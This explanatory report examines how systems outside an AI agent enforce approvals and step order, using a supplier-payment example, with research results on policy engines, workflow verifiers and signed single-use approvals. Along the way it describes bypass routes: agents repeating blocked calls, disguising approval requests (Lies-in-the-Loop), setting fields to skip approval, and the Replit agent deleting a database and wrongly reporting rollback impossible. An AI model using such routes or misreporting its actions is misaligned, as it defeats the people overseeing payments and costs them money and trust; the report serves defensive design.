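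A simple payment gate checks only for the approval, so it releases the money even if the manager was never told the price. A better gate checks the whole history and blocks the payment, but it can't change the fact that the manager consented without knowing the price. Kang and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusion. Every beginning of a valid sequence must itself be valid, so no later event can make an invalid history valid.

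The company could void the first approval and let the agent disclose the fee and ask again. Under the theorem, this changes the procedure rather than repairing the fault. Asking before disclosing the fee is no longer a violation, as long as the agent then discloses it and gets a new approval before paying. That is probably good enough for a $30 fee, and a gate on the payment can then enforce the rule. It would not be good enough if the agent had emailed confidential bank details to an unverified contact, because nobody can take the information back.

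The number of rules that require an earlier check varies with the type of work. Kang and colleagues classified the written requirements in the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench and counted those that make one action wait for the outcome of another. They found 27 of 50 in telecom, but only 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. In some telecom tasks, the customer makes the repair on their own phone and the agent makes no calls that change records, so a gate on such calls would never run.

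The telecom policy also requires a check after the action. Once a customer has paid an overdue bill, the agent must verify that the bill's status is "paid" before confirming the payment to the customer. A gate before the payment cannot enforce this. A gate on the agent's messages could block the confirmation until the agent has looked up the status, but an agent that stopped after the payment would still leave the lookup undone.

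POLICYGUIDE does not meet the theorem's conditions, as its developers acknowledge. Its verifier is a language model that can misjudge a step, and it normally runs only after the customer sends a message. The system blocks the first unauthorised change, but the block switches off until the customer's next message, so the agent can make the change by immediately repeating the call. If the verifier fails with an error, the agent continues. The improved scores in the previous section are therefore evidence that the system reduces risk, but not that it makes steps impossible to skip.

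### When nobody is left to approve

A gate can also enforce every rule correctly and still leave the work impossible to finish, often because of rules about who performs each step. In *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999), Elisa Bertino, Elena Ferrari and Vijayalakshmi Atluri wrote such rules as a logic program and gave algorithms for checking that the rules are consistent and for assigning people to tasks without breaking any.

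In one example of a tax refund, a clerk prepares a cheque, two different managers review it, a third manager makes the final decision, and a second clerk issues or voids the cheque. An office with only two managers could prepare and review cheques but never complete a refund.

The general question is whether a workflow can be completed, given its steps, the people allowed to perform each one and the constraints between them. Later researchers call this the *workflow satisfiability problem*. For example, a company might have a finance manager who may prepare or approve payments and an agent that may only prepare them, with a rule that no one may do both on the same payment.

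| Prepares | Approves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Breaks separation of duty |
| A | B | B may not approve |
| B | A | Allowed |
| B | B | B may not approve, and this breaks separation of duty |

The workflow is satisfiable, because B can prepare a payment and A can approve it. But if A prepares a payment herself, as her permissions allow, the payment is stuck, because she cannot approve a payment she prepared and B cannot approve anything. This happens without anyone breaking a rule, and "never pay before approval" still holds. The same thing happens if the agent prepares the payment through A's account, because the system then records A as the preparer.

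A monitor can prevent this by looking ahead and refusing any step that would leave the workflow impossible to complete, as Jason Crampton showed in *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* (2005). Here it would stop A from preparing the payment and leave the job to B. The definition of a valid sequence in the intervention-coverage theorem has the same effect if the sequences include who performs each step. "A prepares" is then a first deviation because the workflow can no longer end in compliance, even though no written rule forbids the step itself.

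Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. With *n* people and *k* steps there are *n*^*k* possible assignments, or 6.25 million for 50 people and four steps. Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li proved in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* (2010) that the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also showed that it becomes manageable when there are few steps, as in most approval procedures.

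Wang and Li also asked whether a workflow can still finish when some people are away. In the two-party company, every payment stops when A is on holiday. Adding a second approver, C, would solve both problems and would probably be easier than asking A never to prepare a payment.

### Conditions for a guarantee

For the invoice company to guarantee that no payment skips a step, all of the following must hold:

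1. Every route to the payment passes through the gate, including the routes used for maintenance and recovery.
2. The gate decides before the money moves, and its refusal still holds when the agent tries again.
3. If an earlier action, such as asking for approval, can itself break the procedure, a gate checks that action too.
4. The gate refuses when it has no record of a required step or cannot reach the record. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a fail-safe default. A mistake in such a gate tends to block legitimate payments, which people notice quickly, while a gate that allows whatever it does not recognise can fail silently for months.
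5. The gate is simple enough for people to verify.
6. The evidence for each step is trustworthy. A "bank check passes" event has to come from the program that performed the check, and an approval has to come from the manager and cover this exact payment. Otherwise the agent can walk the state machine to Approved by reporting steps that never took place. Anderson's reference monitor does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the system has already identified every user correctly. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, likewise make faithful facts a precondition of their guarantee for agents.
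7. The agent cannot change the rules, the record or the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can open a file, it is not enough to read the file's access list. Someone must also ask whether O'Hara can change the list, then whether he can change who may change it, and so on. For the invoice agent, those questions extend to the administrator account, the repository that stores the gate's rules and the backup that could restore an older version of them.

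## How does a system outside the agent block an action that comes too early?

Suppose the invoice agent calls the payment function straight after the bank check, before anyone has matched the order or approved the payment. A policy engine with access to the payment's history can refuse the call and return the missing step to the agent. A verifier that follows the agent through the procedure would already have prompted it to match the order. If an ordinary program runs the procedure, the model has no payment function to call, because the program pays once the approval arrives. Researchers have built and tested all three designs, which differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the agent and in what happens when the checking component makes a mistake.

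### Judging each call against its history

FORGE, the policy engine that Palumbo and colleagues built, uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. (An earlier version appeared in February 2026 under the name PCAS.) Its basic approval rule takes one line:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The rule denies a call to a protected function if the engine cannot establish that the call has an approval. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive from the recorded facts as false, so if the approval record goes missing, the engine blocks the call.

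When the agent calls a tool, FORGE works through four stages:

1. **Interception.** Wrapper code around the agent program's tool-calling function suspends the call before it runs. Similar wrappers cover two common Python libraries for web requests, so FORGE also catches a tool that contacts the payment company directly.
2. **Event graph.** FORGE has been recording each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph. An edge joins two events if the earlier one may have influenced the later one. For example, the result of the bank check leads to the model's next message, which leads to the payment call.
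3. **Query.** FORGE gathers facts about the call, the caller's verified identity and everything upstream of the call in the graph. It waits until the policy engine's copy of the graph is up to date, because an old copy might lack a relevant event.
4. **Verdict.** The engine works out everything that follows from the facts and the rules. A denial overrides any permission, and if no rule either denies or permits the call, a default applies.

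If FORGE blocks the call, it returns an explanation, so the agent can perform the missing step and try again.

The one-line rule protects only the functions that someone has classified as protected. If the default is "allow", calls to a newly added payment function would go through unchecked. To fail safe, a company has to set the default to "deny" and write rules that permit a payment only when its approval is present.

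FORGE uses a graph because several agents may be working at once. In a plain log, an approval that one agent obtained could appear just before another agent's unrelated payment. In the graph, the approval counts only if a chain of edges leads from it to the payment.

However, an edge shows only that one step may have influenced another. Each message from a model depends on all the messages in its history, so the approval of one invoice may also be upstream of the next invoice's payment. For example, FORGE's airline rules require the customer's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one for a different reservation.

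### What the policy engine gained and cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested a stricter approval rule on MALADE, a system whose agents search US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug-label records for links between drugs and health outcomes. Before requesting label data, an agent must register for a supervisor's approval, and the user it is working for must have the right permission. The approval is valid only for the agent session that obtained it.

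The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials when they had only instructions, and none with FORGE. The system reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials under each condition. FORGE increased the average trial's duration from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and its cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, because blocked agents had to register and repeat their requests.

Three models also attempted the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench with and without FORGE, always with the written policy in the prompt. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Nearly all the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of model and task in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Success in these was 31 percentage points higher than without FORGE, which suggests that a refusal with an explanation often helps an agent go on to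 complete the task.

But the gain was uneven. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81%. The share of airline tasks that Gemini completed in all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%.

The check is fast. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the policy engine, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's program. Most of the delay elsewhere came from extra model calls after a refusal.

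Strict rules made the agent much less useful on AgentDojo, a test of resistance to prompt injection. Every set-up below used a simple defence built into the test, which repeats the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Protection added to the repeated request | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A filter that limits the agent to relevant tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
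| FORGE, checking where each action and its target came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential calls after any untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The test counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful call. If blocked attempts do not count, the last two rates fall to 0.2% and 0.3%. The last two rows use the same engine, so the large difference in completed tasks comes from the rules. An approval rule that covers only payments would probably interfere much less than either set of rules, because most of an agent's calls are not payments.

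### A scan before the push

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to control a coding agent in VS Code Copilot Chat. Their rules block `git push`, the command that publishes changes to a shared repository, until a security scanner has passed every recent edit. A second scanner must check every edit for passwords and keys, and a third must check changes to the list of outside software the program uses.

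In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to add a search feature to a small web service. The agent inserts the visitor's search text directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The unit tests pass because none of them tries such an attack. When the agent attempts to push, FORGE finds that no scan has passed since the last edit and blocks the push. The agent then runs the scanner, which reports the flaw. After the agent rewrites the command and both required scans pass, the push succeeds.

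A scan covers only the edits upstream of it in the graph, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. The agent also cannot just claim that a scan passed, because the rule checks for the word "PASS" in the scanner's own output. Another rule blocks further edits once 1,000 changed lines are waiting for a scan, so that the scan can find problems before the agent builds on them.

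This is a demonstration rather than a measured experiment. The rule identifies a push by finding "git push" in the terminal command, so a script that pushes without that text in its launch command would probably need a separate rule. Hooks have the same problem.

FORGE can guarantee that its rules hold only if it intercepts every relevant action and records the facts correctly. A program can bypass it by opening a raw network connection instead of using the wrapped libraries. For web requests, FORGE can add the credential itself after a call passes its checks, so the agent never needs to hold the payment key.

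Rules that involve time are also awkward to write, because Datalog has no built-in notion of it. A rule that an approval expires after 14 days, for example, needs extra bookkeeping with timestamps. Rules can also use a language model, but their results are then probabilistic. Palumbo and colleagues show rules with and without a model in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that they split into agents for different contacts. One rule uses a model to check whether a reply to the user's manager reveals private reasons for being busy, and the model may miss a cleverly worded hint. Another, which doesn't use a model, blocks information about an unreleased product from reaching a client until a vice-president's approval appears in the event graph, however the request is phrased.

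Other rule engines for agents work similarly but use less context. AgentSpec, for example, pairs a triggering event with conditions and an enforcement action. According to Palumbo and colleagues' comparison, AgentSpec gives deterministic verdicts and can use a sequence of past events, but it does not trace how those events influenced one another or follow them between agents.

### Tracking the agent's place in the procedure

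A policy engine that checks only payments does not alert an agent that forgets a step and never tries to pay. It also misses faults in steps that involve no protected call, which are gaps in any guarantee under the intervention-coverage theorem. POLICYGUIDE (Kang et al., August 2026) instead checks the agent's progress throughout the conversation.

Before deployment, GPT 5.4 turns the written policy and the list of tools into a workflow graph. Each node describes one step, who performs it and the condition that shows it is complete. Software then checks, for example, that every step is reachable and that every tool that changes records has an authorisation step. The researchers also compared each graph with its policy by hand.

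A second language model acts as the verifier. After each customer message, it reads the conversation and the saved position of every open request. It then moves each request through the graph to the first step whose condition is not met, and the agent receives that step as guidance before it replies. A customer's message is enough to establish a choice or consent, but a tool result must confirm facts about eligibility. Ordinary code saves the positions and rejects any step the verifier returns that is not in the graph.

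In the invoice procedure, once the bank check had passed, the guidance would be to match the order next, so the agent would not have to learn this by attempting a forbidden payment.

Kang and colleagues compared this design with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which checks an agent only when it tries to change a record. The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed in all four attempts.

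| Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | POLICYGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Average | 42% | 46% | 62% |

The retail gains are too small to be statistically significant. The telecom result is the strongest evidence for tracking, because a check on record changes has few errors to catch there. Among telecom tasks that required a permitted change, the success rate over four attempts rose from 4% to 55%.

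Both the graph and the position-tracking seem to matter. On a 40-task telecom subset, Kang and colleagues gave the same graph to FlowAgent, a system that keeps the workflow in the agent's prompt and uses controllers to check its calls. FlowAgent scored 35%, compared with 67.5% for POLICYGUIDE.

PolicyGuard did better than POLICYGUIDE on airline requests that the agent had to refuse. It succeeded in all four attempts on every task, while POLICYGUIDE did so on 92% of tasks. POLICYGUIDE did better against the dishonest customers in the CRAFT test, letting 8.7% of attacks succeed compared with 12.5% for PolicyGuard.

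The verifier also makes mistakes. In 160 telecom runs with POLICYGUIDE, only 56% reached the right result and passed every check of the procedure. In another audit of 18 runs that ended in the wrong result, ten went wrong because the verifier transferred the customer to a human too early. The service adds about $0.40 in model fees to each conversation.

Kang and colleagues call the version they tested advisory because an agent can push through a blocked change by repeating it. They warn against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions. As possible extensions, they suggest continuing to block repeated calls and refusing changes whenever the verifier fails. These would make the refusals binding, but a model would still decide whether each step was complete. For supplier payments, POLICYGUIDE would make more sense as a guide to the agent, with a separate deterministic gate on the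 payment.

### Giving the sequence to a program

An ordinary program can also run the invoice procedure and use the model only to read the invoice:

```
details = model.read(invoice)
if not bank_check(details): stop()
order = find_order(details)
if order is None: stop()
if not wait_for_approval(details, order): stop()
pay(details)
```

Here the model cannot trigger `pay` early, because it never chooses the next step. If a fraudster writes "bank details already verified" on the invoice, the program still runs the bank check. The model may still misread the amount, so the order match, the approval and the payment must all use the same `details`. Otherwise the manager might approve one amount while the program pays another.

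*LLM-as-Code* also allows more flexible programs than this short one. A program can ask the model which stage should come next, as long as the code determines the possible branches. It can also let the model explore a problem in a loop with a maximum number of steps. This structure also makes testing easier, because a developer can replace the model's answer with a fixed reply, such as "approval is unnecessary", and confirm that the program still refuses to pay.

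The paper's main result is on OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper's system completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, while the public leaderboard listed the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. This supports the general claim that code can make long tasks more reliable. But the tasks had no approval steps, and the 72.1% came from a leaderboard rather than a matched experiment.

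*STAGE*, by Luo, Chen and colleagues at the Canadian bank BMO (2026), offers evidence closer to the invoice case. They tested their system on dispute handling, payslip fraud and three public sets of tasks. A language model helps turn the written procedure into a graph, which people review, then freeze. At each step, a model receives only the relevant part of the policy and a limited set of tools. It returns its findings in a fixed format, and a coordinating program checks the format, saves the findings and moves to a permitted next step.

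In all 18 combinations of model and workflow, STAGE completed more cases in all three attempts than a single agent that had the whole policy and managed its own progress. The gains ranged from 7.5 to 66 percentage points.

They then kept the same graph but let the model choose any step in it as the next one. The table gives the share of cases completed in all three attempts.

| Workflow and model | Model chooses the next step | Program chooses the next step |
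|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 92.5% |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 72.5% |
| Bank disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 96% |
| Bank disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 90% |

This is unusually direct evidence about who should control the order, because little else changed between the two columns. Shorter instructions also account for part of STAGE's gain. When the researchers gave every step the full policy text but still let the program control the order, success fell by 22.5 to 74 points.

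The difference was greatest in bank disputes with long procedures. The single agent performed 46% to 70% of the required operations on average, depending on the model, but never completed a whole procedure correctly. STAGE did so in 70% to 91% of runs.

Luo and colleagues used inexpensive models, so it is unclear how much a frontier model would gain. STAGE usually cost more per case than the single agent, and the researchers did not measure the effort of writing and maintaining the graphs. The bank's cases are private, so those results are hard for others to reproduce.

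### Waiting days for an answer

A manager may take three days to approve an invoice. If the server restarted during that time, the short program above would lose its record of which step the invoice had reached. Workflow engines solve this by storing the state of each case. In AWS Step Functions, for example, developers define the states and the transitions between them in a JSON file, and the engine enforces the order.

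At an approval step, Step Functions can generate a token for that case, pass it to the system that contacts the manager, and pause. The case resumes when a program returns the token and reports success or failure. Until then, Step Functions does not start the payment step, and no model needs to be running.

The agent must not be able to return the token itself, or it could approve its own payment. It must not be able to edit the workflow either. AWS warns against broad permissions that let any account user start or change any workflow, and recommends keeping workflow definitions in version control. It also recommends checking inputs inside the workflow, because a crafted input could send a case down an unexpected path. For instance, if urgent invoices skip approval and the model's output includes a field called `urgent`, the model can bypass approval by setting that field.

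A fixed workflow is poorly suited to cases that nobody anticipated. Suppose a supplier sends a corrected invoice together with a credit note for an earlier invoice. A workflow without a branch for credit notes would have to stop or pass the case to a person. Under FORGE, the agent could look up the old invoice, write to the supplier and work out the balance in any order, as long as it waited for approval before paying.

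*LLM-as-Code* concedes that a model that directs its own work may suit open-ended tasks with no known structure. A company can let the agent investigate freely and return a proposed payment, which then enters a fixed workflow for checking and approval. This seems the best fit for invoices, because the final steps stay the same even when the investigation varies.

### Finding a missing approval before deployment

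If a workflow is fixed, a company can look for unguarded routes before any agent runs. The tool Agentproof (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph of the possible steps from programs written with four common agent frameworks, and labels each step by type, such as a tool, a model call or a human decision.

Imagine that a developer adds a shortcut to the invoice workflow, so that urgent invoices go directly from the order match to the payment. To find such a shortcut, Agentproof removes every human step from the graph and searches for the payment from the starting point. If the search still reaches the payment, a route exists that no person guards. The program reports the route as evidence:

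start → read invoice → bank check → order match → pay

Ordinary testing would find this only if someone happened to test an urgent invoice. Agentproof's structural checks are also quick, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

Xavier and colleagues ran a simpler check on 18 workflows, looking for a human step anywhere in the graph. Ten had none. The researchers wrote these workflows themselves and included known kinds of defect, so the result does not indicate how common the problem is in real companies. Some of the ten were low-risk tasks that arguably needed no approval. The check also fails to catch workflows where the human review comes after the payment.

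Even the stronger search depends on correct labels. For workflows written with LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It would miss a step called `manager_approval` and raise a false alarm. It could also mistake a model step called `humanize_reply` for a human one and overlook a missing approval. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for where a workflow pauses, which should be more reliable.

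The search also shows only that the route goes through a human step. If both "approve" and "reject" lead to the payment, removing the human step cuts both routes, so the workflow passes. A company would need a further check of where each answer leads.

Agentproof can also test rules about order, but one of the paper's examples shows how easy it is to write such a rule incorrectly. The rule for approving software deployments is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. By the paper's definition, this requires an approval *after* a deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards satisfies the rule.

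Finally, the graph has to match what runs. Some frameworks let a program add steps or agents during execution, and the earlier result no longer applies once that happens. If one step is an agent with a terminal and a payment key, the graph shows everything that agent might do as a single node.

### What a commercial gateway leaves open

Companies can also rent a policy engine. Amazon's Policy in AgentCore, which checks agents' tool calls at a gateway, became generally available in March 2026 in thirteen regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows the kind of rule it handles well. Only a user called John may process refunds, and only if the amount is below $500. (The accompanying text permits refunds of "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500.)

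Because its rule language is simple, the service can analyse rules before they take effect. AWS describes checks for rules that can never permit anything, rules that permit everything and rules that conflict. When an administrator edits a rule, the analysis can also show whether the new version permits more than the old one. At run time, the gateway omits tools that the rules would always refuse from the list it gives the agent.

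The service is less suited than FORGE to enforcing the order of actions, because it keeps no history that its rules can use, and a record of the approval has to arrive with the request. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, apparently a republished AWS article, describes a function that can add information to a request before the rules are applied. A company could presumably use such a function to look up the approval in its own database, so that the model couldn't supply that information itself. Enforcement would then depend on the function and the database as much as on the rule.

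AWS's *Limitations* lists restrictions on the rules themselves, such as a maximum of 10 KB per policy and no regular expressions for matching text. The larger limit is one of scope. AWS states that enforcement applies to tool traffic that goes through the gateway, and AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the service generates the permitted vocabulary of the rules from the gateway's own list of tools. Several routes to a payment therefore remain outside its control:

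- a payment function that runs inside the agent's own program
- a terminal command or web request that uses a payment key directly
- a call through another gateway that has no policy attached
- anything a tool does after the gateway has allowed the call

Credential confinement closes the first three, provided that only a service behind the controlled gateway holds the payment key.

The last route is harder to block because the gateway can inspect the call but not the tool's code. A tool called `match_order` might match the order and also copy the supplier's bank details to an outside server. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses this by examining tools before an agent may use them. The system reads a tool's description, records its interactions with the operating system and runs it in a mock environment. It then applies logical rules to determine whether to admit the tool.

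One test covered 16 tools, half of them malicious versions of real ones with unchanged descriptions. The best configuration judged 88% correctly. Adding an analysis of the source code exposed more risky behaviour, but the system also rejected harmless tools more often.

ToolGuardian also checks calls during a task, including combinations such as reading a sensitive file and then contacting the internet. It judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but so did a conventional scoring program and a language model given the same facts. The results got much worse when the researchers removed the rules about combinations, so the rules mattered more than the language they were written in. The vetting test covered only 16 tools, and ToolGuardian misjudged some of them, so a company would still be wise to write or review the payment tool in-house.

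## How can the executing system know that the approval is real and covers this action?

A gate can work as designed and still release the wrong payment if the agent can write the approval record or the manager approved something else.

### Evidence the agent cannot write

An `approved: true` field that the agent can set is only the agent's own claim, and such claims can be wrong even without an attacker. After the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it told him a rollback was impossible. But the restore worked, according to *Authorization you build*, a set of slides from a UT Austin computer science course.

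*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists more reliable sources of evidence for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The table shows four of them.

| Fact | Source the checker accepts | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The authenticated session | The model's explanation |
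| What kind of action it is | The tool's registered profile | The agent's label for the action |
| Why the agent may use this resource | The user's original grant, or the verified output of an earlier step | A mention of the resource in some text |
| Which earlier step the call builds on | The checker's own record of accepted steps | The agent's claim |

The checker, RAC, starts from what the user authorised for the task and can only narrow that authority as the task goes on. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to find free meeting slots in her calendar. The assistant reads the calendar and then tries to search her email for context. An ordinary permission check would allow the search because the assistant has standing access to her email. RAC blocks it because neither the user's authorisation for the task nor the output of an accepted step covers her email.

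RAC verifies an earlier output by comparing *hashes*, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash, so if the agent cites an altered version of the calendar output, the hash of that version won't match the one RAC recorded.

RAC missed none of the 1,008 artificial workflows that it should have blocked, while the best simpler check missed 509. But the researchers built these workflows around the rules that RAC enforces, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code follows the rules. When they tested plans from a language model that had no information about RAC, RAC blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it encountered (93%), compared with 69% for the simpler check. Most of RAC's misses involved earlier notes whose origin the test data did not fully record.

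The prototype would need changes to handle the invoice, because it requires everything a call relies on to come from a single earlier step. It would reject a payment that draws directly on both the bank check and the order match.

### Why approving a summary is not enough

Even a genuine approval may not cover the action that follows. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) studies coding agents that write their own approval requests. An attacker who controls such an agent, for example through planted instructions, can make a dangerous request look harmless. The security company Checkmarx described this attack in 2025 and named it Lies-in-the-Loop. In Weng's example, the person approving sees "Apply the recommended editor settings", while the command downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

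The invoice agent could similarly write "Pay the September invoice, $48,000, bank details checked". This summary has no account number, so a manager who approves it has not approved any particular account.

Weng sets four conditions for a trustworthy approval:

1. A trusted program, rather than the agent, describes the action, and it works from the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, even if the command disguises it.
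3. The person reads and answers the request through a channel that the agent cannot write to or answer.
4. The approval works only for that exact action.

Weng's prototype covers the description and the link to the exact action, but it relies on the channel being secure and the agent having no way around the system. To enforce the link, it stores a hash of the approved command and refuses any command with a different hash. In a small test, it refused all three swapped commands.

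Describing a command truthfully is much harder. Weng ran the prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90% of them, most only as impossible to inspect, and let 10% through without a warning. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect. Frequent warnings encourage people to approve without reading. Trusting more programs would reduce the needless warnings but let more abuse through.

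Payments are easier to describe, because a transfer has only a few important fields and a program can show all of them to the manager.

### Binding the approval to one payment

A *bound approval* is valid only for one exactly described action, usually for a limited time and a single use. For the invoice, the company could run an approval service that the manager can log into and the agent cannot. When she approves the payment, the service creates a record like this one:

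```
payee_account:      EXAMPLE-BANK-1234
amount:             48000.00 USD
invoice_hash:       7c1e...
preconditions:      invoice unpaid, supplier active,
                    bank check passed, order match passed
approver:           finance-manager-02
expires_at:         10:15 today
single_use_number:  f39a...
signature:          b80d...
```

Most of these fields follow UT Austin's example, in which an agent publishes a make-up quiz. The approval specifies the students, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. It is valid only if nobody has attempted the quiz yet, and it expires after 15 minutes.

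The service computes the signature from all the other fields, using a private key that only it holds. Other systems can use the matching public key to check that no field has changed, but they can't create a new signature. The agent can therefore carry the approval to the payment system, which can detect any change the agent makes to it.

The bank usually has no copy of the invoice or the order, so the company needs its own payment service to check the approval before it contacts the bank.

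| Field | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|
| Signature | The fields are exactly as the approval service wrote them |
| Approver | This person may approve $48,000 and did not prepare the payment |
| Expiry | The approval is still in date |
| Payee account and amount | Both match the payment request |
| Invoice hash | A fresh hash of the invoice on file gives the same result |
| Preconditions | Each one is still true in the company's live records |
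| Single-use number | No earlier payment has used it |

### What each field catches

Suppose the manager approves the payment at 10:00. At 10:02 the agent reads an email with planted instructions and asks to send the $48,000 to a different account. The *payee account* in the request no longer matches the one in the approval, so the payment service refuses. If the agent also edits the account in the approval, the *signature* check fails.

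Suppose the correct payment goes out at 10:03, but the agent receives no reply and sends the same request again at 10:05. The signature is valid, the account and amount match, and the approval has not expired. The executing system rejects the repeat because its *single-use number* has already been used. The precondition "invoice unpaid" might also block it, but only if the company's records have updated within those two minutes.

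The payment service has to check the number and mark it as used in one operation, or two copies of the request could arrive together and both pass. It also has to do this before it contacts the bank. If it crashes after marking the number, the approval is used up even though the payment may not have gone out. Somebody then has to check with the bank before asking the manager for a new approval, but that delay is better than paying twice.

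In the third case, the supplier replaces the invoice with a corrected one for $44,000, while the agent still asks to pay $48,000. The request matches the approval and the number is unused, but the *invoice hash* is different. If the company instead blocks the supplier at 10:04 on suspicion of fraud, the invoice stays the same and only the *precondition* "supplier active" fails.

Many agent frameworks lack some of these protections. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) could test eight of them on whether an approval covers only the action the person saw. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved conversation, so anyone who can edit that conversation can change the payment after the approval. In five frameworks, restoring an earlier saved state lets an approved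 action run twice, because the approval has no single-use number or expiry. These results cover the frameworks' documented approval features, to which a company can add its own checks.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes storing the complete call when the agent asks for approval and later running the stored copy. This prevents changes to the arguments, but their meaning can still change. If the call is "pay the supplier's default account", somebody can change the default after the manager approves. In an example from *Matoi* (2026), a configuration update adds a data export to a support operation without changing the operation's name.

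*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem *stale consent*. Its test used 1,377 actions that agents proposed in four simulated settings. When people's consent covered only a tool, a session or a call's arguments, 7.8% of the proposals led to an unsafe effect broader than the approved one. The paper's system, EffectGuard, does a trial run, asks for approval of the specific effect and checks again just before execution. It let none of these broader effects through.

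Refusing whenever anything had changed also prevented them, but it blocked harmless actions too. The invoice hash is similarly strict, since even a supplier correcting a typo in an address will trigger a new approval. That extra step seems reasonable for a $48,000 payment.

### Keeping the payment key away from the agent

A bound approval has no effect unless the company cancels the agent's own payment key and gives a new one to a *credential broker*, a service that uses or releases credentials only after checking that the required steps were completed. In the invoice case, the payment service can be the broker.

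A broker can check the approval and then give the agent a credential that expires within minutes and works only for this payment. But the credential can be only as narrow as the receiving system allows, which is why a token for managing web domains could delete PocketOS's database. If the bank cannot restrict the credential to one account and amount, the agent can pay anyone until it expires.

The other way is for the broker to make the call itself. The agent submits the approval, and the broker builds the payment request from the approved fields and sends it. The agent never holds a key and cannot add anything to the request. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for outside services that cannot hold a change for inspection. It also requires that the receiving service can recognise a repeated request, so that a retry does not pay twice. Having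 the broker make the call is the better design for supplier payments, because its safety doesn't depend on how finely the bank can restrict a key.

The broker becomes an attractive target, since it holds a key that an attacker could use to pay anyone. The company has to protect the approval service's signing key just as carefully, because a thief could use it to forge approvals.

Asking the manager to approve every small payment would also be tiresome. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that fit it go ahead. It recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and making it revocable. A standing approval for the monthly phone bill, with a fixed account and a maximum amount, would fit this advice. A standing approval for all payments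 would remove human oversight from them.

### Standards that carry the details

The company can build part of this on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service. An authorisation server asks a person for consent and then issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. The token's permissions are usually written as a *scope*, a short label such as "payments", which cannot express "$48,000 to this account".

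*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), a 2023 standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field called `authorization_details`. In one example, the field describes a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A" and includes the recipient's account number. The authorisation server shows these details to the person and, if she agrees, makes them available to the payment system, usually inside the token. The payment system then has to refuse any transfer that doesn't match them.

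This covers the payee account and the amount. The standard does not make a token single-use or recheck an invoice, so the company has to add those protections itself. There is also no standard way to decide whether one request falls within another, because each service defines its own fields. The details normally travel through the user's browser, where someone could alter them. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore tell developers to sign the request or send it directly to the authorisation server if tampering is a concern.

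A second 2023 standard, RFC 9470, *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), lets a payment system refuse a request and require a stronger or more recent login from the approver. For example, it might require that the manager logged in within the past five minutes. The agent's program sends her to log in, receives a new token and tries again. The new token shows when and how she logged in, but not what she approved, since she could have logged in to read a report.

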